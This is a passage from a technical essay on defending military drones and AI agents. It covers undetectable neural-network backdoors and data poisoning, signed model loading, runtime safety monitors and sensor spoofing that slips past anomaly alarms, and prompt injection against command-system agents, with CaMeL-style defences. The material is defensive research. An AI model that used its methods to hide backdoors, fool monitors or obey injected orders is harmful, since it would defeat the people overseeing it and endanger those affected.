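The other version hides the backdoor from testers who can read every weight and all the training data. Many training methods begin with random numbers, which the supplier replaces with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The supplier then follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, involving either lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. The proof covers only two simple types of model, each with a single layer of random features, so it doesn't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a modern detector.

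*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides, so the supplier's secret gives it no real advantage. The paper's own construction works for deep networks and gives the key's holder a provable advantage. It changes the distribution of the finished weights so little that even a test with unlimited computing time could hardly detect the difference. But the first layer must be a fixed random compression of the input, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. This backdoor also has a different effect, which is to let the key's holder find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

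*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 method to standard image networks. In one test, the trigger made a backdoored network classify 93% of ships as trucks, compared with 33% for a clean network shown the same altered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%, which an owner might notice if they had a clean network for comparison.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what neural network verifiers can do. Suppose a fast verifier that never gives false proofs could show that honestly trained networks of some type are robust. In a backdoored network of the same type, every image has a slightly altered version that gets the wrong label, so the verifier could never prove that network robust. Running the verifier would then tell the two networks apart, which contradicts undetectability. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no such verifier can exist for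 any type of network in which a supplier can plant these backdoors. A successful proof is still valid, but it only rules out triggers that change the image by no more than the limit set in the proof, and a coloured roof panel would exceed that limit.

An enemy who can only poison labelled data cannot get this secrecy, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker and the defender succeeded together, and when it was a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.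 The proof does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised to carry the secret. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and an army may get its first ones when the enemy uses the backdoor in battle.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor might still disable it by training the model a little more on clean data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature backdoor can survive this. They also analysed a second defence, adding random noise to every input, much as in randomised smoothing. This works only if the owner knows roughly how large the trigger is, and a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

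Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a method with a proof, which they compare to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers:

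(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

All three questions depend on u, so a wrong answer to "x + y" matters only if the user happens to ask that question. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 attempts, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time.

The method works because the answer to one sum is related to the answers to others. The researchers extend it to learned models when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain combinations of simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. They assume nothing about the model itself, which may come from an enemy, but they show that any such method must assume something about the true answers. A model that estimates a vehicle's fuel consumption from its load and speed might qualify.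 Nobody has found a similar relationship among the labels of photographs, where knowing what is in a thousand random pictures doesn't help determine whether the next one contains a tank.

### Proving which model is running

An army can protect an approved model file much more reliably than it can protect the training. SHA-256, the hash function MAVLink uses to compute its message tags, also works on model files. Changing a single weight changes about half of the hash's 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a drone that stores the approved hash can detect a substitute.

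The drone must also check that the hash is genuine, since an intruder who can replace the model file may be able to replace the hash stored beside it. The approving authority signs the hash with its private key, and the drone checks the signature with the public key. This is safer than a shared key like MAVLink's, because someone who captures the drone finds only the public key, which cannot be used to sign a new model. An older model with a known weakness would still have a valid signature, so the drone should also store the latest version number and reject any model with a lower one.

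Provenance records extend the protection to training. Each person or company that handles the model signs a statement that lists the hashes of what it received, describes what it did, and gives the hash of what it passed on. If the record is complete, an inspector can trace the file on the drone back to particular images, training code and random numbers. The AI Now Institute points out that military models often aren't separate from commercial ones, whose makers disclose less and less about their training data. The record may then begin with a finished model from somebody else.

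A signed statement can still be false. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a supplier could instead prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program correctly. A backdoor can hide in the random numbers used in training, so the buyer would have to provide them, or the supplier would have to prove that it drew them fairly. Proving that the training was done correctly takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The method also works only when the supplier provides computing power and does not design the training, because otherwise the buyer has no agreed program to check against.

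Measured boot addresses a different gap, between the approved file and what the computer actually runs. When the drone starts, a small piece of permanent code hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the model. A security chip combines the results in a register that software cannot set directly:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the hash of the next component)

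If an attacker swaps the model, the final value in the register changes, and there is no known method for finding further components that would restore it. Before take-off, the ground station sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. This prevents an attacker from replaying an answer recorded before the drone was compromised. Measured boot only reports what started, so designers often combine it with secure boot, which blocks anything without a valid signature from starting.

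These mechanisms suit formal verification well because engineers can specify them exactly. The specification for the program that loads the model might be that it never starts a model without a valid signature and a high enough version number. The proof resembles the one for the command handler, with a few more branches. The specification must also require the loader to run the same copy it checked, or an attacker could swap the file between the check and the start. Researchers have already verified code for SHA-256 and common signature schemes, and Firefox uses parts of HACL*, a collection of verified cryptographic code. The proofs still assume that the signing key is secret, the hash function is secure and the hardware works, and they don't cover bits that flip in memory after loading.

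Intruders like those on Quantum Systems' update server could replace a model there, but a drone with a verified loader would reject the replacement unless they also had the signing key. If the supplier trained a backdoor into the model before the army approved it, the model passes every check, because the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the security chip reports the expected value. A model that learned from the enemy's decoys also passes these checks.

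Provenance records are still useful after poisoned data has reached a model. If an army learns in March that a supplier has been corrupt since January, it can look up which models were trained on that supplier's images, withdraw them and retrain them without those images. Without the records, it would have to distrust every model it owns.

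## Verified monitors around an untrusted controller

Signature checks can ensure that a drone runs the approved model, but not that the model flies safely. Runtime assurance limits what a bad model can do in flight by using a verified monitor that switches control to a simple backup controller before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. How well this works against an enemy depends on the monitor's rule for switching and on how far the enemy can falsify the readings the monitor uses.

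### What the monitor checks

Engineers first decide which states to allow, such as every position above a minimum altitude. A system in an allowed state may still be unable to avoid a forbidden one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which no brakes can stop in time. The monitor therefore keeps the aircraft inside a smaller group of allowed states, called the safe set, from which the backup can keep it in allowed states indefinitely.

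For simple motion, engineers can work out the safe set in advance as a formula. For more complicated aircraft, the monitor can test one state at a time by simulation, repeating these steps many times a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be one step later if it carried out the command.
3. From that state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre.
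4. If the simulated flight stays within the allowed states and ends somewhere the backup can remain indefinitely, the aircraft carries out the command. Otherwise the backup takes over.

A quadcopter can end the manoeuvre in a hover, while an aeroplane can circle over safe ground. If the backup can recover the aircraft now, each pass through these steps ensures that it can still do so at the next pass, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a simulation checks only separate moments of the manoeuvre, so a strict proof also has to cover the time between them, for example by making the allowed region slightly smaller.

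In the original Simplex architecture of the 1990s, engineers certified both the switching logic and the backup before use. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends this to systems with many parts by adding assume-guarantee contracts, like those the HACMS researchers wrote for the Little Bird. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Instead, its monitor checks each recovery plan during flight and stores the last one that passed. If the backup then proposes a bad plan, the aircraft follows the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues proved their design safe and applied it to neural networks that steer groups of simulated F-16s. The aircraft never collided, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

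Many newer monitors, called safety filters, calculate the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed. This makes for smoother flight than switching abruptly to a backup, but it takes more computation.

### A drone that must not fly too low

Suppose a drone descends at speed v towards a minimum altitude, the floor, and its backup can slow the descent at a rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the drone is in the safe set only if

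height above the floor ≥ v² / (2a).

When descending at 20 metres a second, with a recovery acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. A monitor that starts the recovery 40 metres above the floor stops the drone exactly at the floor.

Now suppose an attacker makes the altimeter read 30 metres too high. The monitor still starts the recovery at a reading of 40 metres, but the drone is actually 10 metres above the floor. It crosses the floor at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 10), or about 17 metres a second. If the floor is the ground, the drone hits it at more than 60 kilometres an hour. The proof is still valid, but it assumed an accurate altimeter, so its conclusion no longer holds.

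If engineers know that the altimeter is never wrong by more than 30 metres, they can add 30 metres to the margin. The monitor then starts the recovery at a reading of 70, when the true height is at least 40. They can allow for other errors in the same way. Suppose the altimeter may be 3 metres out, the speed reading 1 metre a second too low, and wind may reduce the recovery acceleration to 4.5. The monitor then needs

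21² / (2 × 4.5) + 3 = 52 metres

instead of 40. Larger margins restrict what the drone can do. With a 30-metre allowance, an altimeter that happens to read 30 metres too low makes the drone pull out at 100 metres, which may be too high for useful photographs.

If an attacker can add an error of any size to the reading, no margin is large enough.

### How far a hidden error can grow

Most aircraft have some protection against false readings. The flight software predicts each reading from the aircraft's recent motion and raises an alarm if the reading differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold. To stay hidden, an attacker must keep each false reading close to the prediction, but this does not necessarily limit the total error.

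*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates that limit for attackers who control every sensor but avoid setting off the alarm. In its main example, a simple mathematical system with two variables, ordinary noise can cause an error of at most 1.22, while an undetected attacker can cause one of up to 19.37. A safety filter with a margin for the smaller error worked under normal conditions, but a simulated attack drove the system out of its safe region. With a margin for the larger error, the system stayed safe in both cases. A margin that allows only for natural noise may therefore be far too small against an attacker.

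Lowering the alarm threshold reduces the attacker's influence but causes more false alarms. In many of the systems that Stafström and colleagues generated at random, the threshold could fall by a quarter before false alarms became much more common.

For some systems there is no limit. Stafström and colleagues prove that a limit exists only if errors die away without correction. A drone's position error doesn't, so a drone that starts out 10 metres wrong about its position and gets no good position readings will still be at least roughly 10 metres wrong a minute later. An attacker who controls all the position readings can therefore build up a large error in small steps.

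For example, suppose the drone gets ten satellite positions a second and moves its own estimate a tenth of the way towards each one. Suppose also that its motion sensors predict its movement between readings perfectly, and that the alarm goes off when a reading differs from the prediction by 2 metres. The attacker's false position drifts away from the true one at 1 metre a second. The difference between reading and prediction rises to 1 metre and stays there, so the alarm never sounds. After a minute the drone's estimate is about 59 metres wrong. A monitor that makes the drone brake 39 metres before a boundary would then act when the drone was 20 metres past it.

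*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in existing detectors, which react well to sudden jumps but raise no alarm for a long time under slow drift. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which false satellite signals can pass a drone's own consistency check.

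False satellite signals have also interfered with the missions of US border-protection drones near Mexico, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). The best-known military case, the American RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011, is less certain. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) says only that its GPS signal is believed to have been manipulated. Both cases show why a monitor should not depend on satellite navigation alone. The survey adds that small drones usually lack the extra sensors for thorough cross-checks, and that a skilled attacker can evade the simpler checks they do have.

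### Estimating position when some sensors lie

A drone with several independent sensors may be able to work out its true state even when some of the readings are false. If three altimeters read 40, 40 and 70 metres, and at most one can be under attack, the third is probably wrong. If four altimeters read 40, 40, 70 and 70, the drone cannot tell which pair is correct.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a general version of this for systems that follow linear equations. No method can guarantee recovering the true state, however false the corrupted readings are, unless fewer than half the sensors are under attack. For almost all such systems, recovery is possible whenever that condition holds, so a system with five or six sensors can tolerate two corrupted ones. The sensors can measure different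 things. For example, speed readings can be used to calculate how much the altitude should have changed, so false altimeter readings have to be consistent with them over time. The method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain all the readings. This search can be very slow when there are many sensors, so the paper also gives a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

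Their theorem assumes that sensors that aren't under attack are perfectly accurate. *Secure State Estimation* (2015), which DARPA helped to fund, allows for noise and derives the best error limit an estimator can achieve. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes methods that can recover the exact state with more than half the sensors under attack, but only under conditions that engineers would have to check for each aircraft.

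A monitor can work without knowing the true state, because it only needs a command that is safe in every state that might be the true one. If two altimeters read 40 and 70 metres and at least one is uncompromised, the monitor can act as if the drone were at 40. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) develops this idea into a method for calculating a set of states that is guaranteed to contain the true one. The method needs only one uncompromised sensor at any moment, as long as the sensors overlap enough in what they measure.

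An attacker who can make one altimeter read falsely low can exploit this caution to trigger the backup at will. The drone will not hit the ground, but it may never get low enough to do its job, or it may climb into view of the enemy's air defences.

Tan and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on a real quadcopter. They told it to fly round a square path inside a permitted area 6 metres across, then falsified one of its eight position and speed measurements in four ways, using a constant value, random noise, a reading scaled down to a quarter, and a reading shifted by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the permitted area in every case except random noise. The new filter leaves out each measurement in turn, computes which states fit the rest, and picks a command that is safe for all of those states. It brought the drone back inside the area and kept it there.

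This is good evidence that the method can run on a small drone, but weaker evidence that it can withstand an enemy's transmitter. The researchers inserted the false data in the drone's software instead of sending false radio signals. The second set of measurements was a copy of the first, so the test did not involve two independent sensors with their own errors. The safety proof assumes that a safe command always exists. When the filter found none, the drone stopped in the air, which an aeroplane cannot do.

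Three satellite receivers on one drone may all accept the same false signal, so an army should count them as one sensor against this attack. A barometer, a ground-tracking camera and motion sensors are much harder to deceive together. Isolation on a kernel such as seL4 can stop a hijacked program from altering the monitor, but it doesn't protect against a false reading that arrives through a permitted channel. According to the seL4 Foundation's 2026 programme, the safety manual from Kry10, a company whose operating system runs on seL4, lists faulty inputs as a separate hazard from memory corruption.

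### Evidence from aircraft

The longest record of such a monitor in military service comes from the F-16 fighter, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would hit the ground, allowing for error, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

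Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that the pilot later met members of the squadron that had tested the system.

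The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other F-16 pilots flew into the sea or the ground and died in the last two months of that year. Popular Science describes two more pilots who passed out over Nevada within six months of each other and survived because of the system. The published totals differ slightly, probably because the counts stop at different dates:

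| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* | 11 F-16s | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not stated |

The laboratory also says that flights into terrain account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, but the 98% is an estimate rather than a measured result.

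These saves are strong evidence that an automatic monitor can take control at the right moment in a real fighter. They cover only the emergencies that happened, so they are not a formal proof. They also provide little evidence about cyberattacks, since in none of the published accounts was an enemy falsifying the aircraft's altitude or terrain map.

Much of Auto GCAS's design also depends on decisions outside the mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and say when they would want a recovery to begin. Based on these flights, they set the system to act no earlier than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still prevent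 a crash.

The system also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This makes sense with a pilot on board, because a faulty monitor could otherwise fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. On a drone, the same rule would leave the unverified network in control just when an attack had disabled a sensor. A drone probably needs a monitor that responds to the failure by switching to a simple backup that can land or return home without the failed sensor.

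In September 2023, learned controllers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to in any of the dogfights. Because these pilots served as both the monitor and the backup, the flights provide evidence about the AI and the test procedures but do not prove anything about an automatic monitor.

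The programme had made 21 test flights with the X-62A by that point. Even 21 flights without an intervention would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 13% of flights need one. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time, so the flights did not all test the same system.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme came closer to the arrangement that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Collins Aerospace and its partners put several monitors around a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They used formal methods to generate some of the critical components, and in a demonstration, the system kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. The proofs covered those components, but the evidence for the complete system came from the demonstration. Taxiing is an easier case than flying, because an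 aircraft on the ground can usually just stop.

### Rules a monitor can and cannot enforce

Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors at several levels of an aircraft's software, from those that keep the aircraft stable to those that check its planned route and tasks. Most research has focused on the lower levels. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly prevents collisions and similar physical dangers. Its own monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These rules concern the mission, but they still use quantities that a computer can measure or calculate.

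Engineers can also write rules about time, such as "if the radio link fails, start returning within 10 seconds". HAMR, a DARPA-funded toolset, can now generate monitors for such rules on seL4 systems, according to the seL4 Foundation.

Rules can conflict even when each is easy to check. If the drone is close to both the ground and a border, the only manoeuvre that avoids the ground may cross the border. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may leave its permitted area to avoid a crash. Separate proofs for altitude and airspace do not show that the drone can obey both rules at once. Engineers need either a backup manoeuvre that satisfies both or a clear decision about which rule takes priority.

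A weapon-release interlock enforces one of the easier military rules to state. It might allow a release only if an authorised officer has signed an order for that area, the order has not expired, the drone is inside the area, and no protected site on a stored list lies within a given distance. The backup action is simply to keep the weapon. Engineers can prove that no network command releases the weapon unless all these conditions hold according to the drone's position reading, clock and stored data.

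Whether a building is a lawful target depends on who uses it and for what, whether civilians are inside, and how the expected harm to them compares with the military advantage. A camera shows only a roof, and a thermal sensor shows only warm rooms. The same building may house families one week and a headquarters the next without looking any different from the air. *Science of Safe AI* gives definitions of safety ranging from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen", and the workshop found safety particularly hard to define in military uses.

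| Rule | What the monitor must check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above a minimum altitude | Altitude and speed | The altimeter is wrong |
| Stay inside assigned airspace | Position and speed | The satellite signals are false |
| Release no weapon without a valid order | Signature, time and position | The officer signed an order for the wrong target |
| Attack only lawful targets | The use of a building, the people inside and the likely harm | Nobody can reduce these to sensor readings |

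Suppose an attacker causes an image classifier to label a bus as a missile launcher, and an officer who trusts the label signs an order to attack it. Because the signature is valid, the drone is in the right area, and no protected site on the list is nearby, the interlock releases the weapon, as its specification requires.

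## Language models and agents in command systems

Officers who sign strike orders increasingly rely on software to collect and summarise reports and suggest what to do next. Some of this software contains language models, and some of those models work as agents that can also send messages, search databases or run programs. An enemy who can add text to such a model's input may be able to influence both the officer's decisions and the agent's actions.

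### What American forces use

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the campaign against Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. A single system is probably easier to defend, but a false report in Maven can now mislead people who used to work from separate systems.

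GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, mainly for office work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher figure, so officials may be counting users in different ways. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the service by April. Officials plan to put the most capable commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks, where a hijacked agent could do much more harm.

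The US Army's Project Griffin is a pilot programme for agents that defend its networks. The agents are meant to read data from network sensors and respond to intruders automatically, at first together with a human operator. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, who worries about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that adversaries can attack. The Army therefore wants a record of every action, a master kill switch and an undo function. These requirements are sensible, but an undo function can't recall a secret that an agent has already sent out. The agents will also have to read text that intruders wrote, such as file names and web addresses in the sensor data.

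### Why a model can obey a document

Ordinary software can keep orders and data apart. A drone's command handler looks for a message's tag in a fixed place, and nothing written elsewhere in the message can change what the handler does with the tag. Prompt injection, in which text in a document acts as an order, is possible because a language model calculates the next token of its answer from a single sequence of tokens that contains its developer's rules, an officer's request and the documents.

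Developers put markers around each part of a language model's input and train the model to ignore instructions inside documents. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the model processes them with the same weights as everything else. Training makes the model less likely to obey a document, but nothing in the computation rules this out. Engineers also can't stop documents from affecting the output, because then the model couldn't summarise them. Sometimes an officer wants the model to follow a document, such as a maintenance checklist.

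Suppose the ground station's model can retask the reconnaissance drone. The enemy could let the unit intercept a report containing an order, apparently from headquarters, to move the drone to another valley. While summarising the report, the model may carry out the order.

### Why proofs about small networks don't reach language models

Verifiers of image classifiers check a simple range of images, described by an upper and a lower limit for each pixel. They cannot handle text because texts have no comparable range. Adding the word "not" can reverse an order, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning the same. The number of possible inputs is not the obstacle, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible reports of 1,000 tokens, fewer than the 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ images in the earlier example.

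Language models are also far larger than the networks in the verification contest, and they repeatedly multiply together values that depend on the input. The bounds a verifier calculates therefore tend to loosen with every layer, and a model has dozens of layers. In the 2026 contest, even two small image networks that multiply values this way gave most verifiers trouble.

A faster verifier would still need a specification, and nobody has written a mathematical definition of a misleading summary or an unjustified recommendation. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the same problem in arms control. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron signature, but a model's weights and code have no external signature that shows whether the model will follow a launch order it was told to refuse. Researchers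 have therefore turned to proving properties of the software around the model.

### Fixing the plan before reading the report

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is the best-known example. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that it treats the model as a black box and adds a layer that controls what the model's output can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from.

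If the officer asks for a summary of the morning's reports, the planning model might write this:

```
reports = read_reports(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", reports)
show_to_officer(summary)
```

The forged order to move the drone is in `reports`. Even if the quarantined model treats the order as genuine, it can only return text. The program has no step that retasks the drone, and the text in `reports` cannot add one.

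Sometimes the plan does need to retask the drone. The officer might say, "Send the drone to wherever the latest report puts the enemy column":

```
report = read_latest_report()
place = quarantined_model("Where is the column?", report)
retask_drone(place)
```

Here the enemy can choose the destination by forging the report, so the design also needs labels that mark which values to trust. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual system, in which every value is either trusted or untrusted and anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The intercepted report is untrusted, so `place` is too. If the policy lets `retask_drone` accept only trusted values, the interpreter blocks the call whatever either model writes. The officer can then check the location and either approve the call or give a different location.

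Labels can protect secrets in a similar way by listing who may read each value. If one report is for the commander, the intelligence officer and the drone operator, and another is for the intelligence officer, the drone operator and an ally, then only the people on both lists may read a summary of the two:

{commander, intelligence, operator} ∩ {intelligence, operator, ally} = {intelligence, operator}

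The policy would stop an agent from sending that summary to either the ally or the commander.

### Testing and proving the controls

Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to apply these rules to agents that run commands on a computer. Flowsh records which files and websites each command reads, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden messages before they leave. In one test, the researchers assumed that an attacker could write all of the model's output once the model had read the attacker's text. All 51 attacks succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything, while none of 40 attempts succeeded against Flowsh. This is a much harder test than checking whether a model can be tricked by a particular phrase. But the 40 attempts were repeats of at most 19 attacks, so they can't rule out errors in Flowsh itself.

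A machine-checked proof can cover far more cases. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses Isabelle to compare an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can use it to tell two secrets apart only if the attacker could also do so with the imaginary one. This definition allows useful disclosures. If an agent's job is to tell friendly units where the nearest fuel depot is, an injected request for the depot's location reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, but an injected request for the radio codes reveals more.

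Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if its monitor removes every tool an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. Before then, the agent has read nothing from the attacker that it could obey. Afterwards, the monitor denies any call that the attacker's text causes, and a denied call has no effect that the attacker can see. The attacker therefore sees only what the imaginary agent would have shown him. Removing the tools after the agent has read the text is too late, because the model may obey it before the tools are gone.

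The theorem assumes that the agent can reach its tools only through the monitor, that each injection causes a single call, and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to retasking a drone, which need not reveal anything. A monitor that had taken away the retasking tool would still deny the call. An agent that has to reply after reading a report can't work under this rule.

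An error in the software that tracks the labels can make a good policy useless. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such errors in CaMeL. Their main example, adapted here to a secret about whether a unit has left its base, works like this:

```
moved = True
tmp = True
if unit_has_left: tmp = False
if tmp: moved = False
if moved: send_message("moved")
```

If the unit has left, the third line changes `tmp` and labels it secret. The program then skips the change in the fourth line, so `moved` stays true and keeps its public label, and the program sends the message. If the unit is still at its base, `moved` becomes false and the program sends no message. Anyone who receives the message therefore learns that the unit has left, even though this is secret and CaMeL labels `moved` as public.

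Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda, a new language for agents, and used Lean to prove that its labels rule out leaks like this one. Secret data can't change the probability of anything a public observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running. It also applies to the interpreter that runs the agents, so there is no gap between the verified design and the working software.

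Connecting agents can undo CaMeL's protection. Suppose CaMeL protects both an intelligence agent and a drone-tasking agent. The intelligence agent sends its summary of the forged report to the tasking agent, which treats the message, including the enemy's words, as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on three CaMeL agents that handled job applications. Their solution gives each message one field for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction field. With 100,000 agents already built on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon would have to apply a rule like this wherever its agents exchange text.

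### The cost in completed tasks

Protection of this kind prevents agents from finishing some of their legitimate work. Many of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agents read. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on the full set. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss on a different set of professional tasks, where CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. They had set no policies, so the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance, and it seems to shrink as models get better at planning.

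Policies add to the cost, as the next table shows. In one of the systems listed, from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), agents must write programs in Haskell. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that could break the policy.

| System and tasks | Completed without policies | Completed with policies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
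| CaMeL, banking | 67% | 38% | Garby and colleagues |
| Language-based control, messaging | 71% | 38% | Garby and colleagues |
| LLMbda, banking | Not tested | 75% | Garby and colleagues |
| Flowsh, office work, nobody to approve exceptions | 94% | 59% | Kim and colleagues |
| Flowsh, office work, with a perfect approver | 96% | 88% | Kim and colleagues |

LLMbda does well partly because its planning model can specify in advance which untrusted data a task needs. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan can allow the payment step to use the amount on the bill. The model makes this decision before it reads any outside text, so an attacker can't influence the decision. When the researchers removed this option from one model, task completion fell from 75% to 63%.

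The averages probably understate the loss of functionality for intelligence work. Without anyone to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted data with secrets, as intelligence sections do all day. The untrusted label also spreads to every summary of an untrusted report and every plan based on that summary. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this spread and found that a better arrangement of agents and tools reduces the loss but can't fully prevent it, so somebody eventually has to examine a piece of information and declare it trustworthy.

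### Forged reports, tired officers and bad policies

Suppose the forged report contains no order and only states that the enemy column has turned south. The quarantined model summarises it accurately, and the officer moves the drone. Every label is correct and no step violates a policy. The system can show the officer that the summary is based on an untrusted source, but it can't determine whether the source is lying.

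Garby and colleagues saw the same thing. Only two of 1,296 attacks on LLMbda succeeded, and both replaced a file of payment instructions that the user had told the agent to follow. They note that other systems of this type fail on similar cases. Blocking all untrusted files would have stopped both attacks, but also genuine payments.

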